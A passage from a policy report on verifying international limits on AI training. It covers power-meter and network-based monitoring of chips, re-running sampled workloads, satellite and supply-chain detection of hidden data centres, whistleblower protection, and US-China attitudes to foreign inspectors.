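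| **Disguised training** | Caught at least 99% for three of four disguises, and 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Caught all 188 hidden episodes, half of them within three seconds | One of eight disguises worked. It hid up to 73% of readings, but a day's monitoring caught at least 87% of runs |
| **False alarms** | Counted in the 97% | One in 8.8 hours of declared work | 1% of readings, or 0.1% of runs in the day-long test |

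These are good results for early experiments, but even a few false alarms per chip would overwhelm an inspector at a real site. If each of 20,000 chips had a monitor with the false-alarm rate that Kimpson measured, the site would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could also reduce the number of alarms by monitoring a sample of chips or waiting until several gave an alarm together. The site meter would be easier to manage. A 1% false-alarm rate on five-minute readings means about three false alarms a day, but the day-long test would give a false alarm only about once in 1,000 days of honest work.

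Disguising training also slows it down. In small-scale experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguise that evaded the site meter raised the computation needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. At that rate, the 29-day run on 10,000 chips in the earlier example would take 56 to 106 days, giving inspectors more time to notice it. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28% to 69%. An operator with the resources of a state might find disguises that slow training less, and Kimpson and colleagues did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The site meter can also misidentify other work with a regular cycle as training.

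Kimpson's method depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. The software learns what this work looks like from one set of recordings, and a second set determines the level at which it raises an alarm. When Kimpson left idle chips out of both sets, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice at once. When Kimpson left them out of the first set only, the alarm level rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes, with no sign of a fault. An operator could also keep the monitor from detecting training by running training during the recording. Inspectors could catch some of these failures, but not all, by running a known training job and checking that the monitor flagged it.

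Power measurements can also reveal confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments that used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models, and even users' text. Inspectors may not need such detailed measurements, since the software's accuracy hardly changed when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold. A slow meter on the whole site would probably reveal even less, because it measures the combined power use of thousands of chips. The operator could avoid the problem by supplying readings from the sensors built into the chips, but the operator's own software reports those readings and could falsify them.

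### Narrow links between groups of chips

Inspectors could also make forbidden training impractical by restricting the data links between chips. When many chips train one model, they have to combine their results after each step, including an adjustment for every weight. For a model with 100 billion weights, those adjustments take up about 200 gigabytes. Chips that serve users send out only text, so 128 chips each producing 1,000 words a second would together send less than one megabyte a second.

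Scher and Thiergart suggest letting chips communicate freely within groups of 128 while limiting each group to a very slow link with the rest. If each training step had to send 200 gigabytes over a link that carried one megabyte a second, the transfer would take 2.3 days, whereas a normal step takes about a second. A run of 100,000 steps would last more than 600 years. Inspectors would need to check the cables and monitor the equipment that limits the flow, but they would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think the setup would require only minor changes to existing technology.

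A group of 128 chips could still train a model on its own. At the speeds assumed earlier, it would take about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but only 226 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. Under a treaty that strict, the groups would have to be smaller, or inspectors would have to check what each one was doing.

Newer methods make training harder to distinguish from serving. Developers are learning to train models across distant sites by exchanging results less often or in compressed form. If they could cut the traffic a thousandfold, the 2.3 days would shrink to just over three minutes. Scher and Thiergart consider progress in this kind of training one of the main difficulties for verification, because sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could take part in a much larger run.

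Narrow links are less of an obstacle to training reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train these models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and then adjusting their weights to favour the successful attempts. Generating the attempts is the same kind of work as answering users, and the results are text, which a narrow link can carry. A restricted group of chips could therefore do much of the work for a training run while another site adjusted the weights. The group would need new copies of the weights from time to time, and each would take 2.3 days to arrive, so a limit on incoming data would slow the run but might not stop it. Narrow links are good evidence that nobody is training a large model from scratch across these groups, but much weaker evidence that nobody is improving an existing model.

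A proposal from October 2026 would build the restriction into the chip. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two of its authors, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, describe chips that can run existing models efficiently but restrict certain operations that training requires. Manufacturers would make only these chips for perhaps ten years. Inspectors would then need to check what kind of chip was in a server, which is easier than working out what the chip was doing. But older chips would remain in use and need monitoring, and models running on the new chips could still produce text that helps train a model elsewhere.

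### Re-running a sample of the work

The methods above can indicate that chips are probably serving users. To check whether the chips did the work the operator declared, inspectors could repeat a small sample of it and compare the results. Suppose a hidden run took 4% of the site's 175 million chip-hours in a year, and the operator covered it with false records. If inspectors re-ran 75 chip-hours chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one false record. If the hidden run took only 0.1% of the chip-hours, they would need to re-run about 3,000 for the same chance.

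Cankaya's design shows how this could work without letting confidential data leave the building:

1. Devices called network taps read the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers. They compute a hash of each piece and send only the hashes to the inspectors. A split fibre gives the operator an identical copy of everything the taps send.
2. The operator keeps the original data and writes a list of the work to which each hash belongs.
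3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator brings the matching data into an isolated room inside the data centre.
4. Each side's own computer in that room checks the data against the hashes, repeats the work and checks that the rules allowed it.
5. If the two computers agree, they release a minimal result. When there is no problem, this can be just the list of hashes they checked.

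The hashes commit the operator to a record before anyone knows which parts the inspectors will choose. If the operator can't produce the matching data, it fails the check. If rerunning the work gives a different result, the record may be false or there may have been a technical fault. If the two computers disagree, nothing leaves the room until someone has investigated. A dishonest inspector could program a computer to disagree on purpose, passing out one bit of information each time, so Cankaya wants a limit on the number of such faults.

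Inspectors could check a declared training run in a similar way. Developers usually save copies of a model as training proceeds. Inspectors could pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them and see whether they arrived at the second. If the developer had saved 1,000 copies at equal intervals, repeating ten of them would take about 1% of the original computation. One remaining problem, according to Baker and colleagues, is how to detect code and data that an operator has designed to pass such a partial check.

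Until recently, rerunning an AI computation often gave slightly different results even when the operator was honest. Computers round off numbers, so the order in which they add them matters. A computer that keeps three digits gets 1,000 if it adds 4 to 1,000 twice, because it rounds down each time. It gets 1,010 if it adds the two 4s together first. AI chips do billions of such sums in parallel, and an operator could blame a suspicious difference on rounding. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), inspectors can reproduce a model's answers down to the last digit if they know the hardware, the software versions, the weights, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they handled at once. Only the number of requests changes much from moment to moment. If an operator reported all five, it could no longer blame a difference on rounding,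 and the check would become pass or fail.

A matching result proves that the declared work produces the recorded output, but not that the chips did nothing else that day. Baker and colleagues would therefore use power meters to estimate the chips' total work, and inspectors would check that the declared work added up to that total.

Technical faults could still cause political trouble. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day, so if one honest re-run in a million failed, inspectors would face a few false alarms daily. The agreement would soon collapse if governments treated each one as a violation, but they could not accept every excuse without letting cheats pass off violations as faults. Cankaya recommends thorough testing beforehand to learn what ordinary faults look like, and an agreed procedure that always determines whether a failure came from error or malice.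 The draft does not set out this procedure.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the isolated room. This mathematical technique lets a computer show that a statement is true, for instance that a particular model gave a particular answer, without revealing anything else. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that can prove this for a model's answers, for each step of a training run, or for a single property of the training, such as whether the developer added the promised noise to protect people's data. These proofs take a great deal of extra computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a much faster method that checks only part of the calculation, but for now it exposes some of the model's internal values. Operators who most wanted secrecy would probably have to wait until the slower proofs need less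 computation.

### Six layers, half of them available soon

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers. They argue that each layer, if states built it fully, could verify an agreement alone, and that several together would cover each other's weaknesses. Their estimate applies to projects that use thousands of chips over several months, not to small ones.

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main difficulty |
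|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own work for confidential analysis | The fullest view of what the chips did | States must trust the suppliers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices read the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declaration | Engineers can add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
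| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate the total work, and secure computers re-run part of it | Engineers can add them to existing chips | Both sides need secure computers for the re-runs, and someone has to make and install the sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
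| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Simple, with precedents | Some employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence by their own means | May not need the other side's consent | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The three human layers need relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, a violation would escape all six about 1.6% of the time, but it would escape the three human layers alone 12.5% of the time. The human layers are also the least independent, because a small and loyal team could keep a secret from colleagues, interviewers and spies.

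In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They thought that in less than two years engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant device, which would sit beside a chip and check its work. Two years later, the power experiments described above had covered only a single real chip at a time or a simulated site. The company Amodo Design hosted the chip in both close-range experiments, so other laboratories have yet to confirm that the results carry over to different equipment. Cankaya's system is a design on paper that would use parts already on sale. Cankaya hopes to keep its price below 10% of the price of the chips, and ideally below 1%. For 20,000 chips at the price in MIRI's draft treaty, those limits would be about $62 million and $6 million.

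The field is small but attracts growing attention. Over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss re-running, sensors and proofs (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) profiled some of the field's engineers for TIME.

Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often stand in for missing technology. This is convincing for their first goal, since people can count chips that have no secure keys, and guards can protect servers that have no reliable seals. It is less convincing for their second, because an inspector who walks freely around the building still can't see what the chips are computing. Extra access would help with this goal only if it included the code, the records or the chips themselves. Inspectors could then make recordings like Kimpson's or read through a training program, but they would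 also come much closer to the secrets that the operator most wants to protect, and following the work of 20,000 chips by hand would take a great many inspectors.

### Computation and danger

Even a perfect inspection of this kind would show only what the chips had computed. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors proved that a model took less than a certain amount of computation, someone would still have to work out whether models below that limit were safe. The answer would also change as algorithms improved, and the inspectors' measurements would not reflect that change.

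Cankaya doubts that the total number of operations is enough even for a more modest agreement. A government may want to know whether developers use only approved models, or whether anyone uses them for fraud or help with weapons. Inspectors could not tell either from the total. Cankaya's taps would therefore record evidence of every workload, which would make the system more useful but also give an intruder much more to steal.

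Tests of the finished model could fill part of this gap. Both sides would agree on the tests and run them in a secure area of a chip that accepts only code they have both approved. The operator would not have to hand over the weights or see the inspectors' questions, which matters if the questions concern biological weapons. A hash would identify the tested model, so inspectors who later re-ran a sample of the site's work could check that the model serving customers was the one that had passed. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions to be available soon, but warned that existing chips may not be secure enough against a hostile state.

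Passing a test would give limited assurance. If a model gave no dangerous answers to 1,000 questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At a million similar requests a day, that would mean up to 3,000 dangerous answers. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble what people will really ask, but someone who wants to misuse the model will look for questions the testers missed. Testers can't start until there is a model to test, so they may learn of a danger only after the developer has created it. Counting computation is a cruder measure, but inspectors can use it to spot a possible problem during a training run and to decide which models to test most carefully.

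Neither method would reveal much about research to improve algorithms, which leaves little physical trace, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes. In a data centre with 20,000 chips, a team testing new training methods on 100 of them would use 0.5% of the capacity, and it could honestly declare every experiment. Inspectors would need to question the team to learn what the experiments were for. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent by giving inspectors an explicit right to interview a facility's staff.

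## How could undeclared data centres be found?

Inspectors can't rule out an undeclared data centre elsewhere, however thoroughly they check a declared one. Challenge inspections address this problem by letting inspectors enter a building that the host has never declared, but somebody has to identify the building first. Baker and colleagues therefore treat visits to suspected sites as a supplement to their six layers of verification. The suspicion has to come from other evidence, such as an unusual building, missing chips or information from an employee.

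### What can satellites see?

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and much of the equipment that removes it has to stand outdoors. Epoch AI, a research institute that maps AI data centres from public sources, looks in satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. If it can't find a site in the images, it searches for documents such as building permits, which often give a more precise address. Images taken over time then show when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. Construction takes months or years, so other governments have many chances to notice a large site before it opens.

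Researchers can also estimate a data centre's computing power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts one Google site in Nebraska at the equivalent of about 199,000 H100 chips, with 237 megawatts of power for its computers. Such estimates help researchers check owners' claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that company announcements about sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis did not match the activity visible on the ground.

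These companies were not trying to hide their data centres. Smaller sites are harder to find even when nobody hides them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the visible signs of a data centre fade as the site gets smaller. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. A cooling tower on a building that small would look unusual in the United States, where only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger ones. A thousand H100s can use the same kind of cooling as hospitals and hotels.

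The table shows these signs alongside the time each site would need for a forbidden training run. As in the earlier example of 16 H100s, the times assume low-precision (8-bit) arithmetic at half the rated speed, or about 10^15 operations a second per chip.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Large substation and cooling plant | 3 hours | 12 days |
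| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually heavy cooling for the size of the building | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like a hospital's | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | 16 kW | Nothing distinctive | 2 years | 200 years |

How much a treaty could rely on satellites therefore depends on its compute threshold. If it banned runs above 10^26 FLOP, the level Belfield uses, a site small enough to pass for a hospital would need three years to break the rule. Under the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, the same site would need 12 days. A violator could also link several small sites. Ten sites of 1,000 chips each would reach 10^26 FLOP in 117 days if the distance between them did not slow the training.

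### How reliable are the estimates by size?

In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues rate satellites and aircraft as very useful to foreign verifiers for sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, somewhat useful at 1,000, and of no use at 100. They rate power monitoring as very useful down to 10,000 and of no use below that. These ratings suggest that a site of 100,000 would be hard to hide and that one of 10,000 could probably be found. A site of 1,000 might or might not be found, and one below 100 would be difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 and much less detectable below that.

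Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this figure rests on a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below, but four are too few to establish the size at which detection fails. Intelligence agencies may do better with better images and other sources, though detection would be harder if a government tried to hide its sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000.

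Data centres with a given amount of computing power are also becoming harder to detect, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Ten megawatts there supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents today and would support about 22,900 by then. If satellites can find only sites above 10 megawatts, the largest site they miss could have nearly three times as much computing power in two years as it could today.

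Power use can help narrow a search. Data centres draw a heavy, steady load, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. Public satellite images often show the transmission lines that very large users need. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, enough to power about 75,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre. Such a search may be practical for very large users of electricity, but it would be hopeless at 100 kilowatts because millions of ordinary businesses draw that much.

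Verifiers would also need electricity records from the state they suspect, unless they could get them by spying. The records would omit a site that generated its own power, although its generators might be visible from above.

### Following the chips

Inspectors can also track chips from the factories that make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. If inspectors tracked every new chip to a monitored site, they would only have to search for chips made before the agreement began.

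That older stock is large. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them, and attributed 1.1 million to China in general and about 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site. This limit is not very reassuring, because a million chips could fill 100 sites with 10,000 chips each.

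Inspectors may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI located data centres holding 15% of the world's advanced AI chips, although it looked only for large sites and used only public sources.

Smuggled chips are even harder to trace. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. The range is so wide because the information is poor. Many of these chips are probably scattered among companies that wanted to get round American export controls, so the estimate is weak evidence of a secret government project. But even 100,000 H100s in one building could complete a training run at MIRI's ceiling in about three hours.

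Baker and colleagues suggest checking the locations and owners of a random sample of chips, from the factory to the scrapyard. If 100,000 of the 20.2 million chips had gone to a secret site, a sample of about 600 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 10,000 had, the same chance would require a sample of about 6,000. But honest owners also lose and scrap chips. If they could not account for 1% of them, the smaller sample would include about six of these chips and three from the secret site. Verifiers would learn that chips might have been diverted, but not where to send inspectors.

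The sampling also depends on complete factory records. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a plant for advanced AI chips today. A government could more easily underreport the output of a known plant, so an agreement with China would need access to Chinese manufacturers' records and probably visits to their factories.

Customs and bank records might show where some of the missing chips went. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports that far exceed what a country's declared data centres need. They cite as a precedent the American programme Blue Lantern, in which officials check buyers of military equipment before granting a licence and again before and after shipment. Banks could report unusual purchases, as they already do for suspected money laundering. At MIRI's price of about $31,000 per H100, a bank might well notice an order for 10,000 chips, which would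 cost over $300 million, but a hundred chips would cost about $3 million, an ordinary business purchase. These methods would work best against private companies and countries that import their chips. A government hiding its own project controls its customs service, can pay from a secret budget and may buy from domestic factories.

### The people who would know

A hidden data centre needs builders, electricians, guards, suppliers and accountants as well as AI researchers. According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI's paper on its 2023 model GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's paper on its Gemini models listed 1,254. If 200 people knew the purpose of a secret site, and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it that year would be 87%. If only 20 people knew, the chance would be 18%.

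A government can limit how many people could reveal an undeclared data centre by telling most workers very little. An electrician may install the power supply without learning what it is for. Baker and colleagues add that AI systems could take over more of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could reveal the site, although it would still need people to build and maintain it. In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful to foreign verifiers even for a cluster of 16 chips. That rating seems too high, since 16 chips fit in two servers that one loyal engineer could maintain.

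Inspectors could also seek people out. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who question employees at laboratories and data centres could make an unapproved run extremely difficult to keep secret. This is plausible at a declared site, where inspectors know whom to ask. They would have no list of staff for a hidden site, but they could ask researchers elsewhere whether any colleagues had disappeared from public work, and ask construction firms and equipment suppliers about unusual orders.

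Any employee who reported a violation would need protection from the government committing it. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between verifiers and the most relevant employees, all of the same length so that nobody attracts attention by staying longer. Employees could describe a suspected violation in enough detail for an investigation, but could not hand over models or code. Verifiers would pay rewards only after independently confirming a claim, which would discourage invented ones.

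The draft's offer of asylum to employees who can't safely stay has American precedents. A 1949 law lets the United States admit up to 100 defectors a year, with their immediate families, for reasons of national security or intelligence. In 1992 Congress set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological and other advanced fields. However, a government running a secret project could confiscate the passports of everyone involved to stop them from leaving. It could also complain that a rival was using asylum to recruit spies.

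Vladimir Pasechnik's account of the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how valuable a defector can be. Other informants' reports are false, and an inspection can expose them, though governments may ignore the result. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, which the United States presented to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Within days, UN inspectors visited a site he had described and found nothing to support his account, but the invasion of Iraq went ahead the following month.

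### Evidence that a government cannot show

International inspectors depend heavily on national intelligence services. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from governments rather than through its own work, and they would leave spying to states because an international agency with its own spies would create a new danger for every member.

A government with secret evidence has to decide how much to reveal. If it shows a photograph, a rival may learn how good its satellites are. If it repeats something only a few people knew, it may expose its informant. But if it withholds the evidence, other governments have to trust an accuser that may be mistaken or lying. Many would hesitate after Curveball, the informant whose false claims about Iraqi weapons helped the United States justify the 2003 invasion. The United States took the risk of disclosure in 1993, when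 it let the IAEA's board see satellite photographs of North Korea's suspected waste sites.

Scher and colleagues propose a special division within their technical body that would receive intelligence from all parties and keep it confidential. This conflicts with another rule in their draft, which gives the United States and China everything the technical body receives. As written, that rule would let China read an American tip about a Chinese site. The draft needs an exception that lets a trusted group examine the evidence without passing it to the accused party.

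Public evidence can help a government protect a secret source. Once the source has told it where to look, the government may be able to find the building in commercial satellite images or public permits and present only those. Other governments could check the images themselves. The accusing government could also request visits to several plausible sites at once, which would make it harder for the host to work out which one the informant had identified. But requesting four visits to protect one informant would use a fifth of a yearly quota of 20.

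### Twenty visits and 200 buildings

Even good detection software would produce a long list of suspects. If it examined 100,000 industrial buildings and wrongly flagged one in 500, inspectors would have 200 innocent candidates. Suppose the true site is one of 200 on such a list, and inspectors always recognise it when they see it. MIRI's draft allows the accuser 20 visits a year. If inspectors choose sites at random and never repeat a visit, they have a 10% chance of finding the true one within a year. A three-month training run leaves time for five visits if the accuser spreads its quota evenly, which gives a 2.5% chance.

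| Candidate sites | Chance of finding the site in a year (20 visits) | Chance during a three-month run (5 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 50% |

Doubling the quota would double the chances in the first two rows, but cutting the list from 200 candidates to 40 multiplies them by five. Better intelligence therefore helps more than a few extra visits, and it would also spare the host many pointless intrusions. If an accuser instead made all 20 visits during the three months, its chance with 40 candidates would rise to 50%, but it would have no visits left for the rest of the year.

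Shorter runs make the problem worse. A site with 1,000 H100s could reach MIRI's ceiling in 12 days, and an evenly spread quota allows less than one visit on average in that time. To prevent such a run, inspectors would need to arrive before it began, so they would need warning while the violator was still putting up the building, buying the chips or hiring the staff. A later visit could still find the building and its chips, but the developer might already have copied the model elsewhere.

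Suspicions based on intelligence can also take a long time to test. In August 1998, reports emerged that American intelligence suspected North Korea of building a secret underground nuclear plant at Kumchang-ri. The suspicion proved false when an American team visited in May 1999 and found empty tunnels. In the roughly nine months it took to negotiate and arrange that visit, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could complete more than 20 training runs at MIRI's ceiling.

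## Would the United States and China accept inspectors?

Every inspection scheme for AI needs the United States and China to let foreign officials into their data centres. In 2026 the two governments agreed to warn each other of AI incidents. But President Trump said he did not want to open American AI to China, and Beijing treated American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

### Washington wants warnings but no brakes

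Bessent presented the incident warnings as a way to make the world's two leading AI powers less opaque to each other, in a remark quoted by Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

Trump was less keen on openness. On 26 September, as Xi's visit ended, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was talking about sharing in general, but letting foreign inspectors into an American data centre would be a large exception to that rule.

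By November, Trump's position had shifted slightly. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. He may have meant the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described the same day, or shared tests for new models. The two governments could promise either without admitting inspectors.

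Trump has in effect objected to both limits and access. A duty to declare large training runs would slow nobody down, but checking the declarations would require access. A verified ceiling on computation would raise both objections. The 2024 promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions raised neither, which may be part of why the two governments agreed to it.

### Beijing wants human control but no slowdown

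Xi has repeatedly called for people to keep control of AI. When he did so in July 2026, he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026) connects this complaint with American blacklists and export controls.

In September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about American calls to slow AI development, including Amodei's. The spokesman replied that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the spokesman was responding to Amodei's framing and took no position on any particular mechanism. Amodei's essay had also called for blocking chip sales to China. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that China Daily, a state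 newspaper, dismissed his proposal as a "self-serving bid for profit".

Beijing therefore rejected a slowdown that came with measures to keep China behind. It might respond differently to a limit that bound both countries equally. On 16 November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. But the article did not call for slowing down, and jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view.

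The official talks in Geneva in 2024 went badly. Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to attendees interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that China has grown more confident because it has several capable models of its own. Sullivan and Center give an American view, but Xi's complaint about national security suggests that they understand Beijing's suspicion correctly.

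### Inspectors that both countries already admit

None of these statements mentions inspectors. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the incident channel have no verification mechanisms, so the two governments could agree to them without saying what access they would allow.

Their conduct in other fields offers some clues. Both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention and admit its inspectors to chemical plants. Both have also offered the IAEA a list of civilian nuclear facilities it may inspect, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require this of nuclear powers. But they exclude military sites from the nuclear inspections, and in the test-ban talks China wanted inspections to be hard to approve. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse a chemical inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives him no such right.

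This record suggests that both countries might accept international inspectors at civilian data centres if they could exempt anything sensitive. That would be a start, but the exemptions might cover the most important sites, since the largest data centres can also serve armies and intelligence agencies.

The two countries would also struggle to agree on a fair number of visits. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Suppose this meant 500 large sites in the United States and 100 in China. If each country were allowed 20 visits a year, American inspectors could see 20% of the Chinese sites, while Chinese inspectors could see only 4% of the American ones. China could reasonably ask for 100 visits to inspect the same share, and American officials would probably answer that each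 of their sites held more valuable secrets than a Chinese site.

### What did arms-control negotiators tell Gladstone AI?

Gladstone AI is an American company that wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government in 2024. Its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, have interviewed arms-control negotiators and published an analysis titled "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". Liron Shapira, who questioned the brothers on his podcast *Doom Debates*, called their interviewees the top negotiators in the field and said the brothers had concluded that there will be no treaty if things continue as they are.

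On the podcast, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He also said the United States lacks the technology to verify with confidence that China had stopped. The negotiators may have given more weight to other reasons.

The Senate is an obstacle, since 34 of its 100 members can block a treaty. But governments have agreed to inspections without a treaty. The Senate never voted on the Stockholm Document of 1986, which gave European states and the superpowers a right to inspect military exercises. Nor did it ratify the 2015 nuclear deal under which Iran accepted closer inspection. Such agreements are easier to make than treaties, but also easier to abandon. Trump took the United States out of the Iran deal in 2018, and Beijing would have to consider whether his successor might abandon an AI agreement. Neither agreement put inspectors on American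 soil. A president would need a company's consent or authority under American law to send foreign inspectors into its data centre.

Harris's point about technology is strongest for the agreement he has in mind, in which China stops advanced AI development and the United States has to be sure that it has stopped. The point would be weaker for an agreement that inspectors could check by counting chips.

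Mistrust makes both obstacles worse. NIPP, the think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that China favours international agreements on AI because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law. If that is right, an agreement without inspectors would be foolish, but one with very good inspectors might be worth having. Chinese officials who see American proposals as a trap would presumably suspect the inspectors were part of it.

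A few months earlier, in July 2026, Jeremie Harris had sounded more open to a treaty, saying it was starting to feel as if one with China would "have to be on the table". NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* found the remark notable because Harris is known as a China hawk. His two statements can be reconciled, since a treaty may be both necessary and unlikely.

### Would a disaster change their minds?

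The Harris brothers expect leaders to make a deal after a lethal accident, which they call an "AI Chernobyl". In Jeremie's example, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. Trump then meets Xi directly, and the United States has to make sure China stops. The brothers want Washington to prepare ways to enforce such a deal before it needs them.

Other observers expect a shock to come first. Before the September summit, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai thought concrete joint steps on AI were unlikely and might "need some accident or crisis", according to the Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* argues that specific shocks have often done more than years of debate to bring about rules for new technologies. Its examples include the Cuban missile crisis,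 which helped lead to the partial test ban of 1963.

That example is less encouraging for inspection. Within ten months of the crisis, Washington and Moscow had a hotline and a partial test ban, and neither involved inspectors. Another shock, the discovery by inspectors of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, did lead to stronger inspections, but the IAEA's board didn't approve the additional protocol until six years later.

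A disaster could also make a government more secretive. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks a major incident might change Beijing's policy on releasing AI models for anyone to download. But judging by China's handling of COVID-19, she expects Beijing would keep what had happened from outsiders. It might therefore impose strict rules on its own companies while refusing to let foreigners check whether the rules worked.

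Leaders making a deal in the weeks after a disaster could use only the verification methods that already existed, which is a good reason to develop them early. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues advise the United States to speed up work on tools that would let governments make agreements without trusting each other. They also recommend extending the American lead over China, partly for leverage in negotiations.

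In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to use threats to encourage a deal that binds both sides. Threats might bring China into negotiations, but Chinese officials who signed under pressure would have little reason to help inspectors afterwards.

### Agreement by stages

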